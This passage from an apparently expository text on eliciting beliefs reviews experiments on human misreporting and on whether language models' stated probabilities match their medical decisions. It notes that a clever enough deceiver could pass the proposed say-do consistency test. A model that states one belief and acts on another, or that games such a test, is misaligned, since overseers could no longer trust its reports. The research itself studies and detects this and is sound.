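| Rate for random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Share of deliberate best responses, if all other choices were random | 50% | 28%, or about 38% | 58% |

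The last row makes the experiments easier to compare. If half of all choices in the two-option game were deliberate best responses and the rest were random, 75% would fit the stated credences. By this measure, people were most consistent in the four-box task, although their raw score was lower than in the two-colour game. Mistakes may not be random, so these figures are rough.

A good match between choices and stated beliefs doesn't show that the beliefs caused the choices. Nyarko and Schotter consider the possibility that players picked a colour by some other method and then stated a belief that justified it. Many choices fitted the stated belief but not how often the opponent had played each colour, so they can rule out that players were simply responding to those past frequencies, but not that players used another method.

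Asking for beliefs might also change how people play. Nyarko and Schotter ran their game with 26 other students without asking for predictions, and found only small differences in how players responded to the past. *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* reports a clearer effect in another repeated game, where asking for beliefs with a scoring rule changed play in the early rounds, but only among players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. Asking without payment had no such effect. There, beliefs estimated from opponents' past actions could predict choices better than stated beliefs, the reverse of what Nyarko and Schotter found.

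### When the payment distorts the report

We usually can't tell whether a stated belief is honest, because we don't know the true one. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, got round this by telling people the answer. They told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 80%, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. A binarized rule with an $8 prize rewarded the answers. These were some of the options:

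| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if the urn is red | Chance of $8 if it is blue | Overall chance if red has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants. When participants could see their chances of winning, 41.5% of their reports differed from the probability they had just been told, compared with 21.7% when they knew only that honest reports gave the best chance of the prize. The difference came from probabilities other than one half, where 52.8% of reports were false when the chances were shown and 20.3% when they were not. False reports also tended to shift towards one half when participants could see their chances.

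The table suggests why. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. One participant wrote that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports, but only to 32.5%.

These distortions can change an experiment's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women, and this difference helped explain why more men chose to compete. They reproduced both results when they hid the details of the payment rule. When they showed the details, the gap in confidence disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who competed. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that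 the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

A distorted report creates an apparent mismatch only if the best response changes between the real credence and the reported one. Suppose the target's credence that the signaller is strong is 0.9 but it reports 0.7. With the original payoffs, it should hold off at either credence. If attacking a weak signaller were worth 4 to the target, it should hold off only above 0.8. It would then hold off because its real credence is 0.9, and we would wrongly conclude from the reported 0.7 that it had ignored its own belief. In Wolff and Folli's task, shrinking all four probabilities towards one quarter wouldn't change which box was least likely, so this kind of distortion can't explain the mismatches they found.

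### Four explanations of a mismatch

A target that says "90%" and attacks could be doing any of the following.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Its credence was 0.9 and it attacked by mistake | It chooses differently on another try but reports the same credence, and it makes fewer mistakes when they cost more |
| Belief formed when asked | It had no settled credence, and came up with 0.4 when choosing and 0.9 when asked | Its reports differ when we ask twice, most of all when it feels unsure |
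| Misreporting | Its credence was 0.4 and it said 0.9 | A new payment rule changes its reports but not its choices |
| Wrong assumptions about utility | Its credence was 0.9, but attacking a weak signaller is worth more than 9 to it | It attacks consistently until its reported credence passes some higher threshold |

To separate misreporting from unusual preferences, we could have each target choose twice and report its credence twice in the same situation, and tell it the odds in some rounds. In those rounds we know what its credence should be, so a wrong report suggests misreporting, and a consistent pattern of unexpected choices suggests unusual preferences.

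Preferences are unlikely to explain the mismatches in Wolff and Folli's task. Participants won either €7 or nothing, so their attitude to risk shouldn't have mattered, and they were playing against choices other people had made about a year earlier. Anyone who wanted the money should have picked the box they thought the other person was least likely to have chosen.

Noisy choice explains part of the result. People were more likely to choose the best box when they had reported it as much less likely than the next one, as we would expect if they make large mistakes less often than small ones. But in a second experiment, Wolff and Folli asked 58 people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information. In six tasks, 43 of them changed their answer about which box was least likely at least twice. Overall, the two reports agreed on this only 57% of the time. Errors in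 choosing a box can't explain this disagreement between reports.

Their explanation is that people don't have a single credence to consult. They have a range of possible credences and draw one from it whenever they need it. With two options, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a draw favours the option that is worse according to the person's average belief. The choice and the report then agree with probability

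$$\varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2,$$

since both draws can be right or both wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, they agree 68% of the time, even though the person makes the better choice 80% of the time. A mismatch would then tell us that the person was unsure, which a single reported number doesn't.

The idea also explains why showing people more of the earlier choices didn't make them more consistent overall, a result that had puzzled Wolff and Folli. Information that agrees with people's expectations makes them more certain, but conflicting information can leave them torn. With more information, consistency rose when people's reported beliefs agreed with it and fell when they conflicted with it. In a third experiment, people who felt more certain of their reported beliefs were more likely to act on them.

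That experiment also produced a different mismatch. Wolff and Folli excluded 30 of its 110 participants because, in at least half of the rounds, they chose the box they had called most likely. Random errors wouldn't produce this so often. These participants may have misunderstood the game and thought they had to match the other person, in which case we would be wrong about their goal.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results also suggest that asking people what they believe affects their beliefs, but more systematically. A player might choose without thinking much about the opponent, and consider the opponent's reasoning only when asked for a prediction. This would explain why people who stated their beliefs first were somewhat more consistent. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, cites a related finding by Musolff and Zimmermann. When people were unsure which of two models was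 right, making the models more complex led them to neglect this uncertainty in their actions, although their stated beliefs still reflected it.

Qiao's experiment shows that stated beliefs can depend on what people want. Participants saw a ball drawn from an urn that a computer had selected, and estimated the chance that it was urn X. The ball could have come from either of two sets of urns. When participants would earn more if the urn was X, their estimates rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.4 points among those who relied on whichever set better fitted the evidence, and close to zero among those who averaged over both sets. If people's beliefs shift towards what they hope for, asking them what they believe doesn't completely separate belief from desire.

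### Testing what language models say

Language models raise the same question, but we can't assume that they want money or that they would believe a promise of payment. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test that doesn't require us to know what a model wants. If the probability a model states is the belief it acts on, then once we know that probability, the model's action should tell us nothing more about the true state. If $\theta$ is the true state, $p$ the stated probability and $a$ the action,

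$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p).$$

Suppose a model gives each of 300 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 90 of them have it, so the stated probability is right on average. The model also diagnoses the disease in 100 of these patients. Of those 100, 50 have it, compared with 40 of the other 200. The diagnosis separates patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 20% risk, so the model must have used information about the disease that its stated probability leaves out.

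As long as the evidence affects the model's choice only through its belief about the disease, the choice can't be more informative than that belief. This holds whether the model gives more weight to avoiding missed cases or false alarms, and even if it chooses partly at random. It does require assuming that the model has no preferences about the evidence itself. For example, a model that favoured diagnosing older patients because of their age would fail the test if older patients were more often ill. Yamin and colleagues rule out such preferences because they could explain any behaviour without any beliefs.

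A model that both acts and reports at random would pass this test, so a second test checks whether actions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs, although a clever enough deceiver could also behave this way.

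Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models assessed patients for heart disease and diabetes, and children with fever or unexplained crying. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real medical data, while the tasks involving children used probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

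All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version of the first test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability and the action together than from the stated probability alone.

| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
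| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The discrepancies do average only about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, but they are not small for heart disease. The second test gave better results. Actions clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition.

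Failing the first test doesn't show that a model is hiding something. If its reports vary from one conversation to the next, as people's did in Wolff and Folli's experiment, then the action and the report are two imperfect measures of the same information, and using both will usually give a better prediction than using either alone. Rounding has the same effect, if a model reports 30% for any credence from 26% to 34%. We could check for this by averaging many reports for each patient and seeing whether the action still improved the prediction.

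Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their predictions would be scored by squared error, which is in effect a quadratic scoring rule without payment. This changed Llama's probabilities considerably. The other models' probabilities changed about as much as they did when the models were asked the same question again.

When every signaller defends, the target sees the same thing in every round, so the target's action can't carry information about the signaller's strength, and any stated credence would pass the first test. To make the test informative, we would have to give the target varied evidence, such as readings from an unreliable sensor.

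An honest agent can also fail the test if its action affects whether the proposition is true. Suppose a weak signaller reports a 50% chance of being attacked because it hasn't decided what to do. If the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats, we can predict from the signaller's move whether an attack will follow. This is because the move causes the target's reply, and it holds even if the signaller reported its credence honestly.

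### Inferring beliefs from a whole course of action

A longer record of behaviour may reveal beliefs that a single choice doesn't. If someone walks past two open cafés to reach a third, finds it closed and turns back, we can guess what they wanted and what they believed. In a common method called Bayesian inverse planning, researchers assume that people act more or less sensibly and infer which beliefs and goals would make the observed path likely.

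Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to estimate the preferences, beliefs and goals of simulated pedestrians. Their map had 24 destinations of six kinds, all of them open. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and believed that up to five destinations were closed. It chose a kind of destination, picked one it believed was open, and took a nearly shortest route. The network's input was part of the pedestrian's current walk and 15 of its other walks. If a pedestrian had stopped visiting a favourite place, for example, it might believe the place was closed.

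Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the correct destination out of 24 about 36% of the time, even for pedestrians who were not in its training data. Guesses based on how often the pedestrian had visited each place were right 12% to 15% of the time.

The network was much worse at finding false beliefs. It was right about 76.1% of the individual beliefs, but since pedestrians thought that at least 19 of the 24 places were open, always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs the network found with the share of beliefs it labeled false that were in fact false. The network scored 33.3%, where 100% is perfect and always answering "open" scores zero.

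The belief estimates also did little to improve the predictions. A version of the network without them predicted destinations with an accuracy within one percentage point of the full version's. So a system can predict behaviour quite well without working out what the agent falsely believes. But the estimates let the researchers ask what would happen if a pedestrian's beliefs changed. When they edited the network's estimate to mark the destination as closed, the predicted chance of the pedestrian going there usually fell.

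The network learned to recognise beliefs because the simulator supplied each pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences during training. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would identify these beliefs and preferences. We have no such labels for real people, and someone who stops going to a café may think it has closed or may no longer like coffee. The simulation avoids this ambiguity by keeping preferences fixed.

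### Which beliefs people attribute

People constantly infer beliefs from behaviour, but they mention only a few of the beliefs that would fit. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied how they choose. In their experiment, 41 people watched animations of a player searching boxes for the keys to a treasure. They then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how naturally each described what the player thought. The researchers compared these rankings with those of a computer model that scored each statement in three ways:

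- accuracy, or how likely the statement is to be true given what the player did
- informativity, or how much it would tell a listener who could see the boxes but hadn't drawn conclusions from the player's moves
- causal relevance, or how far the player's moves depended on the belief.

Causal relevance alone correlated at 0.81 with people's average rankings. Accuracy correlated at 0.36, informativity at 0.43, and the two combined at 0.68. Adding both to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. The researchers chose statements that were all plausible, which left less room for accuracy to matter. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which plausible beliefs people like to mention than of how they decide what is plausible.

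The measure of causal relevance is similar to the two-part test for belief. It tests whether the player would probably have made the same moves with the belief and different moves without it. The main difference is that it changes the belief directly, while the two-part test changes what the agent observes. It also gives less weight to beliefs that the player was bound to have, such as the belief that a box is empty just after seeing it empty.

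If people describe the bluffing signaller in the same way, they will say that it expects a defence to deter the target. They are less likely to say that it believes it is weak, because that belief doesn't affect its move.
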